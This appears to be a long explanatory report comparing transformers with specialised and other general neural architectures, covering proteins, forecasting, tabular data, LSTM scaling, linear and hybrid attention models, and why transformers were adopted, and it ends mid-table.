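Replacing attention with convolution made no measurable difference. Replacing both triangle operations hardly affected accuracy on single proteins but reduced it by about 0.04 where molecules meet. Moradzadeh and colleagues warn that the drop might have another cause, because they trained on pieces of up to 256 units but tested on structures of up to 1,100, and because the convolution depends on the order in which the user lists the molecules. All three versions keep the pair table, so the experiment doesn't test SimpleFold's more radical simplification.

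*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) describes Pairmixer, which drops triangle attention but keeps the pair table and triangle multiplication, and trains 1.5 times faster than the standard design. The researchers suspect that the pair table is the important part, because it naturally represents distances. So attention may be the easiest part to replace in biomolecular structure prediction, which is perhaps its most famous success outside language.

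The strongest recent case for more general designs is ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released in May. It gets most of its information from a large transformer trained on protein sequences, and Moradzadeh and colleagues count it among the systems that remove triangle operations entirely. According to its model card, ESMFold2 equals or exceeds AlphaFold3 at predicting how antibodies bind their targets and how proteins fit together. But in a test reported in *biological molecules as language*, where both systems could use related sequences, ESMFold2 scored 79% and AlphaFold3 scored 82%. ESMFold2 also borrows components from AlphaFold3, including the part that places the atoms, and it learned partly from AlphaFold's database of predicted structures. The gap in accuracy has narrowed a lot since SimpleFold, but the more general systems still depend on what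 the specialised ones produced.

### Time series

In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that very simple linear models beat several transformers designed for forecasting on standard datasets. The transformers lost even though forecasting looks like a natural task for them, since a series of hourly electricity readings is a sequence much like a text. A linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. For example, it might give the reading from the same hour yesterday a weight of 0.6 and the one from the same hour last week 0.4. If those readings were 50 and 60 megawatts, the forecast would be 54 megawatts.

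Each model in that comparison learned from one dataset at a time, which suits a linear model because it has few weights. It also assumes that future values are a fixed weighted sum of past ones, which is roughly right for electricity or traffic. A transformer has to learn such regularities from the same limited data, and it can easily fit noise instead.

Forecasting models from the last two years are trained on huge collections of time series and then predict new ones without further training. This gives a flexible design like the transformer much more to learn from, and transformers now do well. Recurrent networks have benefited too, and TiRex, a modern descendant of the LSTM, is close to the best transformers. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares TiRex with two transformers from Amazon on GIFT-Eval, a widely used forecasting benchmark. In the table, skill is the reduction in error compared with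 repeating the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins.

| Forecaster | Design | Skill | 95% interval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Transformer | 30.2% | 26.5–34.5% | 87.8% |
| TiRex | Recurrent | 27.6% | 23.8–31.8% | 79.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Transformer | 19.2% | 11.2–25.9% | 68.6% |

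The newer transformer beats the recurrent network by 2.6 points, and the recurrent network beats the older transformer by 8.4, so the gap between two transformers can be larger than the gap between a good transformer and a good recurrent network. On another set of tasks, Chronos-2 led TiRex by 46.6% to 41.7%, a statistically significant difference. These models differ in size and training data, so the results rank the finished models but can't isolate the effect of architecture.

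Newer transformers have overtaken Chronos-2. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts the time series in several benchmarks into eight categories by structure. In every benchmark, TimesFM 3.0, the latest in a line of Google forecasters that began as a decoder-only transformer, ranks first in at least five of the eight. On GIFT-Eval's short forecasts, its error is 51 to 70% of the error from repeating the last cycle, depending on the category. Chronos-2 is close behind, at 52 to 71%. Extending a straight line through past values does worse than repeating the last cycle in every category, with errors of 111 to 204%. But this method is much cruder than the linear models of 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new forecasters are than those models.

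Forecasting transformers often include parts designed for time series, but these may be unnecessary. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) tests a standard transformer on 98 forecasting tasks not seen in training. A version trained on additional data had the same average error as Chronos-2 (ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.016). On GIFT-Eval, the standard version was statistically level with the strongest baselines. These results are better evidence for generality than a leaderboard win by a specially adapted transformer, because they suggest that an engineer can keep the standard design and concentrate on the data.

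A company with millions of series to forecast has to consider compute as well as accuracy. The compute a recurrent network needs grows in proportion to the length of a series, while the compute for full attention grows with the square of the length. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) presents a family of recurrent forecasters as Pareto-efficient, which means that no competing model is more accurate while using less compute. Transformers are slightly more accurate, but recurrent networks may still be the better choice when compute is limited.

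### Tables

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. For years, boosted decision trees were the standard method for predicting one column from the others. A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment. Boosting adds many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. If the first tree predicts a price of 300,000 euros for a house and similar houses sold for 340,000, the next tree is trained to add some of the missing 40,000.

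Trees seem well suited to tables. They handle columns in different units without conversion, and they can represent sharp thresholds, such as a legal age limit. A table also lacks the neighbourhood structure of a photograph, because the order of its columns carries no information. But it is hard to say exactly when trees have an advantage. *Revisiting Metafeatures to Explain Model Differences on Tabular Data* looked for dataset properties that could explain the performance gaps between neural networks and trees on TabArena, a tabular benchmark, but none passed its statistical tests.

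TabPFN, a transformer now developed by the company Prior Labs, works differently from a tree. It learns in advance from huge numbers of artificial tables generated by a program. Given a new table, it takes in all the rows with known answers together with the rows to predict, and makes its predictions without changing any weights. Attention lets each new row draw on the known rows that are most informative about it. Attention on its own also ignores order, which suits this task because the order of the known rows shouldn't matter.

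The first TabPFN could handle only small tables, and its limits have grown quickly, as *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports.

| Version | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

TabArena has 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Its maintainers selected them from 1,053, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 10 out of 11 games. TabPFN-3.5 is rated 1,866. LightGBM, the best boosted-tree method there, is rated 1,404 after engineers have tuned its settings and combined several versions. The 462-point gap means TabPFN-3.5 would be expected to beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. On the 15 datasets with more than 10,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5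 leads the best tree method by 693 points.

TabPFN-3.5 also takes less time on each new table. It trains in about 2 seconds per 1,000 rows, while tuning and combining LightGBM models takes about 417. But these times exclude TabPFN-3.5's initial training on artificial tables, which its users don't have to repeat. The two methods also learn from different data, since the tree models are trained only on the new table. The result is therefore evidence for the combination of a transformer, artificial data and pretraining, not for the transformer alone.

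Studies of narrower problems have found similar results. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest tree method in the study, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for the tree method XGBoost on 49 datasets. TabPFN still scored higher when the researchers tampered with the data in each of eight ways, though one difference was within the margin of error.

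Standard benchmarks have favoured the kind of table on which pretrained models like TabPFN do best. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a more varied collection of 142 datasets chosen from 1,128. Some have up to a million rows. Others test predictions about the future or about a group absent from the training data, such as patients in a new hospital. The pretrained models were clearly better than trees and conventional neural networks on half the datasets, at least as good on another 20%, and clearly worse on the remaining 42.

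At first they seemed to be weak on several kinds of problem, including predicting the future and tables with many columns. Most of this apparent weakness was due to the size of the datasets. For example, 57% of the datasets that involve predicting the future have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, only having more than 100,000 rows and having to predict for new groups still made a significant difference. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

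TabPFN-3.5 appeared after those experiments and ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned combinations of multilayer perceptrons still score highest on large tables, new groups and predictions about the future, though the gaps are much smaller than before. When tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on new groups and predictions about the future. Its remaining weakness is therefore mainly large tables. The best design there is the multilayer perceptron rather than a tree, and it has even fewer built-in assumptions than a transformer.

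TabPFN-3.5 is far from a plain transformer. It encodes each number partly by its rank within its column, so an income of 40,000 euros might become "higher than 60% of incomes in this table". Separate components summarise each column and row before the main transformer compares rows. Its designers also adjusted the artificial training tables to resemble the kinds of data on which earlier versions had struggled. A pluralist could fairly describe it as a specialised model that uses attention. Still, the same weights can predict loan defaults, diagnoses and house prices, which no single set of boosted trees can do. Without extra training on time series, the weights also forecast better than an earlier version of TabPFN made for forecasting.

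### Wins, ties and losses

| Field | Specialised rival | Data and computation matched? | Transformers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables up to 100,000 rows | Boosted trees | No, transformers also learn from artificial tables | Win clearly |
| Time series | Linear models, recurrent networks | No | Win narrowly on accuracy |
| Image recognition | Convolutional networks | Roughly | Tie |
| Protein complexes | AlphaFold3's pair table and triangles | No, general systems learn from AlphaFold's predictions | Tie on some tests, lose on others |
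| Difficult single proteins | AlphaFold2's pair table, triangles and related sequences | No | Lose, in the case of SimpleFold |
| Tables over 100,000 rows | Multilayer perceptrons, boosted trees | No | Lose narrowly |
| Local features in photographs | Convolutional networks | Nearly | Lose |

The transformer's clearest wins come from the least closely matched comparisons. It tied or lost in image recognition and local features, where researchers came closest to giving both sides the same data and computation. The wins still matter in practice. A bank that wants to predict defaults cares about which method works, and being able to learn from millions of artificial tables is a real advantage. But the wins are weak evidence that the architecture is responsible, because nobody has shown that another design would do worse with the same advance training. TiRex suggests that a recurrent network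 can get most of the same benefit in forecasting.

Built-in structure can partly replace data, which is the best explanation for the early results on images. Seol similarly says that convolutional networks recognised images well with a fraction of the data that later designs required. Suppose that correctly assuming neighbours matter is worth an extra 10 million photographs, and that error falls with the square root of the number of photographs. With a million real photographs, the assumption makes the error 3.3 times smaller. With 4 billion, it reduces the error by about 0.1%. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why an advantage can disappear without becoming a disadvantage. This account fits the tie that Smith and colleagues found better than the theory that built-in assumptions limit a network once data is plentiful.

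An assumption built into a model's design is a handicap only if it rules out something useful. The linear forecasting models of 2022 apply the same weights at every moment, so they can't learn to treat a holiday differently from a working day, even with more data. Each layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby parts of a photograph, but stacking many layers still connects distant parts, so this restriction does little harm.

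The amount of data in a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a transformer will do well. Transformers beat tree-based models on tables with only a few thousand rows because they have already been trained on millions of other tables. Protein researchers did something similar by training on millions of predicted structures when only 160,000 experimental ones were available. Success depends on whether engineers can find or generate enough related data in advance. Generating it takes knowledge of the field, which was built into both the program that invents realistic tables and the specialised system that predicted the protein structures. A general architecture may therefore need fewer specialised parts but still depend just as much on specialists.

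## Transformers against other general designs in language

Transformers first became dominant in language, where they replaced LSTMs. Engineers could train LSTMs in many domains too, so that kind of generality can't explain the change. Transformers may just have learned language better. Language models later became the best-known products in AI, so this advantage alone could account for much of the transformer's popularity.

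Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech researcher and early user of transformers, was working on open-source translation software in 2017. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he recalled that transformers were obviously useful right away because they improved the best translation results by a sizable amount, but that their importance for the rest of machine learning was hard to foresee.

### The gain over the LSTM

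Any design improves with a larger network and more training, so a better translation score alone doesn't show how much better a design learns. Researchers therefore calculate a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 600 units of computation to reach a certain loss and a transformer needs 20, the gain is 30. If the LSTM needs 6,000 units to reach a lower loss and the transformer needs 100, the gain at that level is 60. A single figure can therefore mislead unless it comes with the performance level or the amount of computation.

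Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gain changes as models grow. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The rest of the loss closely followed a power law:

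loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore removed 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's.

Because of that small difference, the transformer's gain grows with computation. When an LSTM gets ten times as much computation as before, a transformer needs only 10^(0.067/0.093), or about 5.3, times as much as before to match it, so the gain nearly doubles. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Both losses are high by current standards, since they correspond to typical probabilities of 0.5% and 1.2% for the actual next token. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the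 amounts of computation researchers used in 2017, the gain came to about 77. They cite two earlier estimates for similar amounts of computation, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50.

The transformer in this comparison includes improvements made after 2017. To measure their effect, Gundlach and colleagues also trained a version with older choices for four components, including the position encoding and the rescaling step. This version's exponent was 0.089, much closer to the modern transformer's than to the LSTM's, so the early design already had most of the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM in rate of improvement.

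These figures count operations, regardless of how many run at once, so the gain doesn't include any time the transformer saves by using chips in parallel. Any direct benefit from the hardware lottery, Sara Hooker's term for an idea winning because it suits the available hardware, would be additional. Hardware could still have contributed to the gain indirectly. Researchers have spent years learning how to train and scale transformers, partly because transformers ran well on their chips, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better training settings might narrow the gap.

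The LSTM was also a plain one with a single layer, and the study excluded later variants of the design. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, so one layer was a reasonable choice for small models, but nobody knows whether it would be best for large ones. Training examples were only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's training signal reached back at most 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn about longer connections. But the short examples also gave the transformer little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant words.

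The extrapolated figures are much less certain than the measured ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered, together with the switch from LSTMs, increased efficiency by a factor of 3,360 at the amount of computation used in 2023. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction changes this estimate to 485 or 35,860. The conclusion that transformers learned language more efficiently than LSTMs is much more certain than any particular number for large models.

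### What attention costs

Attention's main weakness is that long texts require a lot of computation and memory. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, and a model generating text also has to store the keys and values of all previous tokens. Suppose a model has 32 attention layers and stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. For a million tokens, the keys and values take up 131 gigabytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up only 16. An LSTM's memory stays the same size regardless of the text's length.

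Theorists used to have a reason to think that no algorithm could compute attention in much less than quadratic time. In 2022, Duman Keles and colleagues proved that even approximating attention takes essentially quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is roughly that, for some logic puzzles, no method is much faster than trying every combination. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of a weaker hypothesis that follows from the strong one, so both are false, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

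The part of the 2022 proof that survives shows that a much faster algorithm for attention would also give a much faster way to search many vectors for a certain kind of matching pair. The hypothesis was needed only as a reason to believe that this search takes quadratic time. Without it, the theorem gives no reason to think that attention must be slow. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm for attention, because a quick method for logic puzzles doesn't automatically turn into one, so existing transformers need as much computation as before.

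### Linear attention and state-space layers

Engineers can avoid the cost by replacing attention with a different calculation. Ordinary attention takes the exponential of each dot product between a query and a key, so it has to process every pair separately. Linear attention instead passes the query and the key through some function φ and uses the dot product of the results as the weight. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, write the output for a query q as

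output = φ(q)·S / φ(q)·Z

where S is the sum of φ(key) × value over all tokens so far and Z is the sum of φ(key). The model can update both sums as each token arrives and then discard the token.

Here is an example in which φ leaves vectors unchanged and each value is a single number.

| Token | Key | Value | S after this token | Z after this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
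| Second | (0, 1) | 5 | (3, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Third | (1, 1) | 2 | (5, 7) | (2, 2) |

For the query (1, 0), the output is 5/2, or 2.5. Comparing the query with each key separately gives the same result, since the weights are 1, 0 and 1 and the average of 3 and 2 is 2.5. But the sums take up only four numbers, however long the text is. Ye and colleagues point out that this makes linear attention a kind of recurrent network. If queries, keys and values have 128 numbers each, one head's memory holds 128² + 128, or 16,512, numbers. A head with full attention stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory from the 65th token on.

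The example also shows the disadvantage. The query was identical to the first key, but the output was 2.5 instead of the first value, 3, because the third token's key overlaps with the first token's key. Full attention keeps the three tokens separate, so a query such as (10, −10) would put more than 99.9% of the weight on the first token.

Newer designs update the memory more selectively. Gated DeltaNet, which several recent models use, lets old contents fade and reads what the memory already returns for a key before writing to it. If the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, it can add only the missing 2, while simple accumulation would add 5, giving 8.

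State-space layers also have a memory of fixed size, but they come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In a simple version, the new memory is *a* times the old memory plus *b* times the input. If *a* is 0.9, about 35% of an input's effect remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, describes how early versions applied the same fixed rule at every step. Mamba, a later design, adjusts the rule to the current input, so it can learn to hold on to a name and let less useful words fade. Many of these layers can also process a whole training text in parallel, which an LSTM can't do because each of its steps has to wait for the one before.

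### Recall from a few pages of text

Modern recurrent designs have closed the LSTM's gap with transformers on the usual measures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared transformers with three of these designs: Mamba2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. The 64 training runs used models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of data. Models of the same size had the same number of layers and the same training data, and Allen-Zhu trained each one at its two or three best learning rates. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each.

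At 8 billion weights, the standard transformer averaged 66.9% on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The recurrent designs scored between 67.3 and 68.0% and also predicted Wikipedia text slightly better. A compute-equivalent gain based on either measure would therefore show no advantage for the transformer. The large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found are over the LSTM, not recurrent networks in general.

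Allen-Zhu then gave the models a much simpler task. The text contained five sentences stating people's birth years, separated by unrelated Wikipedia passages, and the model had to give the first person's birth year. The table shows the results for the models with 8 billion weights.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Recurrent designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
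| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better version | At most 50.2% |

Four thousand tokens is only about six pages. The gap was wider in smaller models, where one recurrent design had fallen to 72.5% after 500 tokens. If anything, the experiment favoured the recurrent designs. They trained for at least as many steps on the same number of tokens, and the smaller ones also trained on texts three or four times as long and were tested with an extra learning rate.

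The recurrent designs had plenty of room for five names and years, since each layer's memory held about a million numbers. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the question comes last, so the model must learn to keep the names and years while unrelated text passes through its memory. A transformer stores every token and can look for the right one once it has read the question. The recurrent designs improved with size, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would solve the problem. No amount of training would let a memory with a fixed number of bits distinguish all possible texts once they are long enough, but that limit is far from the cause here.

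A popular test of long-text recall didn't reveal this weakness. It hides an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in ordinary text. The recurrent designs found the number almost perfectly, probably because such an unusual sentence stands out more than an ordinary birth year does.

Attention doesn't guarantee good recall either. The standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights answered only 39.8% of the questions correctly when given 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, nearly the longest text it had trained on. A version with "Canon layers" reached 93.1%, although it also used a different position encoding. Canon layers are small additions that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, much as a narrow convolution would. No model of any design reliably beat guessing on a slightly harder question, which asked for Bob's birth year when the text gave only Ann's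 and said that Bob was born in the same year.

Canon layers also helped the largest transformer reach the same score on a broad knowledge exam with about 30% less training text, and this saving didn't shrink between 1.3 and 8 billion weights. A built-in preference for neighbouring words, which the plain transformer lacks, apparently still helps in language after a trillion training tokens. The same layers removed most of Gated DeltaNet's lead over the simpler gated linear attention, so Allen-Zhu suspects that DeltaNet's more elaborate memory rule had mostly been helping the model combine neighbouring tokens.

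### Hybrid models

If recurrent layers need little compute and attention is good at recall, an obvious solution is to use both. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, name Nemotron-H from NVIDIA, Kimi Linear from Moonshot AI, Qwen3.5 from Alibaba and Granite 4.0 from IBM as examples. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 are linear, and four of the 40 layers in the Granite models they studied are attention layers.

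Zeng and colleagues studied how linear and attention layers work together. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value paired with one word. When they cut off a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model after successive layers, it did no better than chance until they included one particular attention layer. In this short task, that layer found the answer, but the three linear layers just before it determined what to look up. Copying those linear layers' output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another made the model answer the first question in 97 to 99% of cases.

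Tan and colleagues list the designs of 11 strong open models as of September 2026. Five of the models have recurrent layers. The table shows three of those five and two models without recurrent layers.

| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion weights | August 2026 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
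| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | None | All 60, of which 57 are sparse |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | None | All |

Sparse attention also reduces computation by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier ones, but it keeps the individual tokens available. All 11 models have at least some layers that can look up individual tokens.

The survey also follows 14 families of models over time. It classifies none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. Tan and colleagues use the word more broadly, also counting models that combine full attention with attention to nearby tokens only, so Gemma 4 would be a hybrid although it has no recurrent layers. Their sample is a selection of documented models and doesn't reflect how many people use each one.

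The Chinese company MiniMax began with hybrids of linear and ordinary attention, went back to full attention in every layer, and then adopted sparse attention. Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are diversifying across developers. They warn against crediting a model's quality to its attention design, since the models also differ in size, data and training.

Comparisons by a single developer can control for more of these differences. The research institute Ai2 has built a transformer, Olmo 3, and a hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, each with 7 billion weights. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, but that overall scores reveal little about their specific advantages. Ai2 therefore compared the two models' predictions for different kinds of token. Allen-Zhu's results support this approach, since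 designs with nearly equal averages differed greatly in recall.

Theory gives weak support for keeping some attention. Ye and colleagues studied a chain of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next, and the model has to finish the chain before it writes anything. Three layers of full attention can complete a chain of two lookups, but one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 linear layers can't if the text is long enough. The proof doesn't assume the refuted hypothesis, but it requires that the number of heads times the size of each head times the bits per number be no more than the text length raised to the power 1/1,024. Even if that product is only 1,000, the text needs 10³⁰⁷² tokens. Linear layers therefore can't fully replace attention in principle, but the theorem doesn't apply to any text that a person or a computer could produce.

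### When a hybrid stops being a transformer

Jonathan Frankle, another AI researcher, bet Rush that "a Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces this wording. The bet depends on what counts as a transformer, and it is still open as of early December 2026.

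Rush took the negative side partly because S4, an early state-space model, was doing well on some tasks, and partly out of optimism that a small laboratory could still come up with something new. By October 2022 Rush expected to lose, and told the podcast that training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid major changes to the design. A better design could therefore exist and still not win by the deadline, so Rush saw the bet as about the sociology of science as much as language processing.

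Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle, but with very different levels of confidence. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, Frankle's chance of winning was 64% in April 2026. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 19 forecasters gave a similar proposition a 98% chance in November 2025, on a question that opened in 2024. The wording differs slightly and both groups are small, so the gap may not mean much. But even forecasters who expect attention to survive have a reason to choose a lower number if they think a hybrid might not qualify.

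The word "Transformer-like" in the proposition leaves open whether hybrids count. On the podcast, host Chris Potts suggested that any model with dot-product attention would lose Rush the bet, and Rush replied that they would "have to figure it out". They were discussing image generators, but the same problem arises with hybrids. Other forecasting questions, both on Manifold, have opposite rules on this. Under one, hybrids with transformer components don't end the transformer's dominance. Under the other, *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" counts as a meaningfully different architecture, though a mixture of experts doesn't.

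One could count a model as a transformer only if most of its layers use attention. Kimi K3 would then not be a transformer, since three-quarters of its layers are recurrent, while MiniMax-M3 would be one. This rule is easy to apply, but the number of attention layers is a poor measure of their importance. The hybrid that Zeng and colleagues truncated could not retrieve anything until they included the right attention layer. It is reasonable to call a model transformer-like if it depends on attention layers for recall, even when they are a minority.

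One could also define a transformer by its overall structure, in which layers that move information between tokens alternate with feed-forward networks. Hybrids fit this definition, but so do the recurrent models in Allen-Zhu's study, which have no attention. A definition this loose would make it almost impossible for Rush to win.

"Transformer-like" probably most naturally means that a model still needs attention to individual tokens for something essential. By that definition, all 11 open models in the survey qualify, and Frankle would win unless the best closed models have abandoned attention without their developers saying so. A stricter definition would be hard to apply because it requires knowing how many attention layers those closed models have, which companies seldom publish.

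The claim that transformers are popular is ambiguous in the same way. Every leading open model still uses attention, but several of their developers now use it in only about a quarter of the layers. For the rest they use recurrent networks, the older idea that transformers were supposed to have replaced.

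## Why transformers were adopted

The designs that led their fields before 2017 have since lost much of their share of the work, whether or not hybrids count as transformers. How much they have lost depends on whether one counts papers, released models or computing time.

### How popular transformers are

In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022. The share of papers on recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the share on transformers rose from 0 to 47%. These figures show what researchers worked on, but they stop just as ChatGPT appeared and count every paper equally, no matter how many people use its model.

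Transformers look less dominant across science as a whole. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning terms and found 4.9 million papers. The most common term was logistic regression, a much older statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which appeared in 11% of the papers, compared with 4% for deep learning. These figures may understate the use of transformers, because the long period favours old methods and a scientist who uses ChatGPT may not mention its architecture. In recent years, convolutional networks have lost share, and terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT" have grown fastest.

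The best record of the adoption of released models is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) classified 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, transformers for text and speech made up about 66% of these downloads, assuming that the categories added to get this figure don't overlap. Convolutional networks made up 8.8%, and LSTMs and their close relatives 0.2%.

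By the same calculation, transformers had about 97% of downloads up to 2022, so their share has fallen. Hugging Face began by distributing two language transformers, which inflates the early figure. Image generators arrived later, and most of them are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture and had 19.5% of downloads in 2025. Many diffusion models contain attention layers, and some are transformers throughout, so part of the fall comes from how models are labelled. Download counts also leave out closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and include old models that software downloads automatically.

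A count of models that programmers build into their software gives a similar figure. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) reports that 61.1% of the 381 pretrained models in 401 open-source projects were transformers. The count does not account for how many people use each project.

Computing time is a closer measure of actual use, but few companies publish it. Google has reported how much of the work on its own AI chips, called TPUs, goes to each kind of network. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures up to 2022, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest.

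| Date | Work counted | Multilayer perceptrons, including recommendation models | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Running models | 61% | 29% | 5% | – |
| April 2019 | Training and running | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Running models | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |
| 2026 | Training | Not given | Under 0.5% | Not given | 74% |

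Recurrent networks still made up as much of Google's AI workload as transformers in early 2020, nearly three years after the transformer paper. The figures for different dates aren't strictly comparable, because some cover training and others cover running finished models. Google may also not be typical, because it invented the transformer.

An architecture's share of computing is also a poor guide to how many projects use it. If a company trains nine convolutional networks for $1 million each and one transformer language model for $91 million, transformers account for 91% of its training budget but only 10% of its models.

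### From translation to other fields

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for replacing recurrence with attention. Attention needs fewer operations per layer when the text is short, it can process all positions at once, and it puts any two words one step apart, which makes dependencies between distant words easier to learn. For a sentence of 50 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of 50² × 512, or 1.3 million, operations, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of 50 × 512², or 13.1 million. At 1,000 tokens attention needs about twice as many operations as recurrence, but it keeps the other two advantages.

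The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, and the larger one in three and a half days. On translation into German, they scored 27.3 and 28.4 on BLEU. The best earlier score was 26.4, from several combined convolutional networks, which used about 23 times as much computation as the smaller transformer. On translation into French, only the larger transformer beat the earlier systems.

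"Attention Is All You Need" also touches on generality across domains, though not as one of the three reasons. Vaswani and colleagues trained a transformer to parse English sentences, and it came close to the best parsers with little tuning. They planned to try images, audio and video next.

In 2018 OpenAI released GPT and Google released BERT. Both were transformers that learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, BERT by filling in missing words, before engineers adapted them to particular tasks with a little more training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrival of BERT as a sociological turning point. Pretraining on unlabelled text had been one speciality within language research before 2019, but it then became the normal starting point because researchers had accepted that a single model could be useful for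 a very wide range of tasks.

The Vision Transformer followed in 2020. The next year, Bommasani and colleagues also listed similar models for speech, tables, proteins, organic molecules and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Transformers succeeded outside language too late to explain why language researchers switched to them. They already accounted for 21% of Google's TPU work in April 2019, a year and a half before the Vision Transformer. Even in October 2022, Google classified all its transformer training as BERT or large language models, although the BERT category may include some image models with a similar design.

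People were impressed mainly by the generality of trained models, which didn't depend on the transformer, although the transformer's success across many language tasks did come early enough to influence its adoption. ELMo and ULMFiT, two pretrained models from 2018, also helped with many language tasks, and both were LSTMs. The transformer made pretraining work on a much larger scale. Bommasani and colleagues likewise describe it as one of three ingredients of scale, along with faster hardware and more data.

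### Four explanations

By 2020, people trying transformers on images already knew that the design could handle many language tasks, so its generality may well have influenced its later spread. At least three other explanations fit the same order of events, but they differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
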